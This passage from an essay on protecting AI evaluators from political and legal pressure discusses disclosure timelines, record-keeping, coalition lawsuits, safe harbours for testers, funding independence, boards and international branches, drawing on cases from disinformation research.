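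Giving up direct reports left only public ones, which may reach a platform's staff too late to correct a false polling date. Alex Abdo of the Knight First Amendment Institute worried that the country was entering the 2024 election "with a blindfold on".

AI evaluators would lose much more if they did the same. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, publishing that fact before telling the developer could help an attacker, so the responsible choice is to warn the developer privately first. Security researchers have a workable compromise. They warn the company, then publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company approves. An evaluator could also keep a public log of when it gave each warning and to whom, leaving out the dangerous details.

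### Records and careful language

Anyone who studies a politically charged subject should expect strangers to read their messages. Racket News obtained material on the Washington centre through records requests and published it in *FOIA Files*. Linvill, at Clemson, said such requests kept taking up his group's time after Congress had lost interest.

The partnership's tickets show why it is a mistake to respond to political pressure by writing less down and deleting more. The recommendations in them embarrassed the researchers and led to some bad headlines, but the same files were the partnership's best evidence and defeated the Hines lawsuit.

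A better rule for evaluators would be to record every decision, why it was made and by whom, and to keep jokes about politicians out of work channels. This would be easy to adopt, but people who write every message with a hostile reader in mind may stop raising half-formed doubts, which are often how someone finds an error in a test. Evaluators can protect discussion of such doubts by holding it in meetings and recording the conclusion.

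### Going to court as a group

The clearest success for a collective body came on 14 July 2026, when the Coalition for Independent Technology Research won the suspension of the State Department's visa policy. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026), Judge James Boasberg found that the policy covered protected research and advocacy "on the basis of viewpoint".

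A foreign researcher who sued alone would have drawn the attention of the officials who could deport them. The coalition could sue on its members' behalf, and one of them gave evidence as "Member A". The coalition also argued that the policy harmed its American members, who have a right to hear from foreign colleagues. Boasberg accepted that the coalition had standing, according to *Anti-Trump judge blocks visa policy designed to protect Americans from foreign censorship* (2026), a post on the law blog internetcases whose headline is critical of him.

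The protection is incomplete. Boasberg declined, for the time being, to bar the government from using information disclosed in the lawsuit to enforce immigration law. The two sides were still arguing about the scope of his order months later. The Knight First Amendment Institute says the policy had already led some researchers to cut back their work or withdraw from public advocacy.

The AI Evaluator Forum is a possible equivalent in AI safety, and could represent foreign staff in a case like this one. Critics would add the forum to their charts of the network, but that seems a minor drawback compared with being able to sue without naming a frightened employee in the complaint.

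### Safe harbours for testing AI models

A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow published rules. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that AI developers make this promise and agree not to close the testers' accounts. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support.

Software security has had similar arrangements for years. Many companies publish rules for reporting flaws, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking. Yet when *Under Pressure* (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, only 23% said they had never received a threat over their work. The sample is small, people who had been threatened were probably more likely to respond, and some of the threats may predate the protections. The survey therefore doesn't show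 that safe harbours fail, but it suggests that testers shouldn't rely on them alone.

A safe harbour would have helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X sued for breaking its terms of service, but not Stanford, whose opponents were a congressional committee and people who said it had censored them. For AI safety, it would mainly help uninvited testers, because evaluators like METR already have agreements with the developers.

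Whether protecting testers benefits the public depends on the rules they must follow. Developers need some rules because a criminal seeking help with an attack could claim to be a researcher. But if the developer alone decides what counts as good faith, it could require testers to keep their findings secret until it agrees to release them. Such rules might make testers safer but leave the public less informed. A fixed deadline for publication, with exceptions only for details that would help an attacker, would prevent that.

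### Disclosure and refusing developers' money

Evaluators can disclose what they are paid and also what they were unable to do. In an early example, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It asks people not to say METR had audited either model. This correction made METR's early work look less impressive, but it also made it harder to accuse METR of having vouched for the models.

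Disclosure also gives critics material, as METR's statement about an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic did. But disclosing a fact is still better than leaving it for a hostile investigator to find, as the Election Integrity Partnership left its recommendations to platforms.

METR refused money from AI companies, but that did not prevent the attacks of September 2026. The Foundation for Freedom Online called METR Anthropic's "favored" evaluator and brought up its chief executive's support for open borders. Bass demanded that Congress investigate METR's supposed dependence on Anthropic.

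But the refusal did change the accusation. Bass could not point to a payment from Anthropic, so he had to trace a chain from a foundation's Anthropic shares to METR's budget. METR can respond to each link, and readers have reason to doubt each one. If Anthropic had paid METR, his accusation would have been simpler and correct.

Refusing gifts from people in the industry means giving up more money as the industry gets richer. Employees of AI companies have pledged huge amounts of stock to charity, and METR cannot take gifts from them while it competes with their employers for the same few specialists. The policy is worth keeping for organisations that judge particular companies, but groups that do basic research or train newcomers have less reason to copy it.

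### Boards from both parties

Disinformation research had very few conservatives to notice when a choice looked partisan. An AI evaluator could help with this problem by putting both Republicans and Democrats on its board. A Republican director could also explain the evaluator's findings to Republican senators who wouldn't return a call from someone linked to effective altruism.

But party membership is weak protection against a president who takes a finding personally. Trump appointed Chris Krebs himself, then fired him and later revoked his security clearance. A board also carries its own risk. If directors from either party can delay a result that embarrasses their side, the evaluator will have eased its critics' suspicion by exposing its findings to actual interference. It would be safer to let the board approve methods, budgets and conflict-of-interest rules, and leave individual findings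 to the staff.

### Separating measurement from advocacy

An organisation that only measures what models can do gives its opponents less to attack than one that also campaigns for laws. Turley drew a similar distinction, and evaluators could adopt it fairly easily. METR, for instance, could report that a model had crossed a company's own danger threshold and leave others to argue about whether to pause.

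Separating findings from advocacy will convince people who object to the advocacy, but not those who object to the findings. It also takes the best-informed people out of the debate about what to do. Young called the chilling of research "the most glaring censorship of all", and evaluators could chill their own work in much the same way if they treated every plain statement of danger as advocacy. Reporting a measurement includes saying that a safeguard failed and that people could be hurt as a result. An evaluator can do that and leave others to decide what law should follow, without hiding anything.

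Shared donors weaken the separation. Separate funders would make it more convincing, but AI safety would lose some flexibility because it has few large donors to divide between the two.

### Working in more than one country

Spreading work across countries protects a field from any one government, although individual researchers are still exposed to their own. Hungarian fact-checkers had reason to fear their own government, and American officials could bar Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index from the United States even though she worked abroad. But no government could close every centre at once. An American evaluator with a British or Canadian branch could keep its staff working and its methods and test results available if a demand or a lawsuit tied up its main office.

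Access to models is harder to move abroad. The leading American models run on American companies' computers, and the US government may decide which foreigners can test them before release. Confidentiality agreements may also stop an evaluator from keeping copies of its evidence abroad. A foreign branch would therefore be most useful for testing models already on sale and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It would also need some local funding to survive if its American parent closed.
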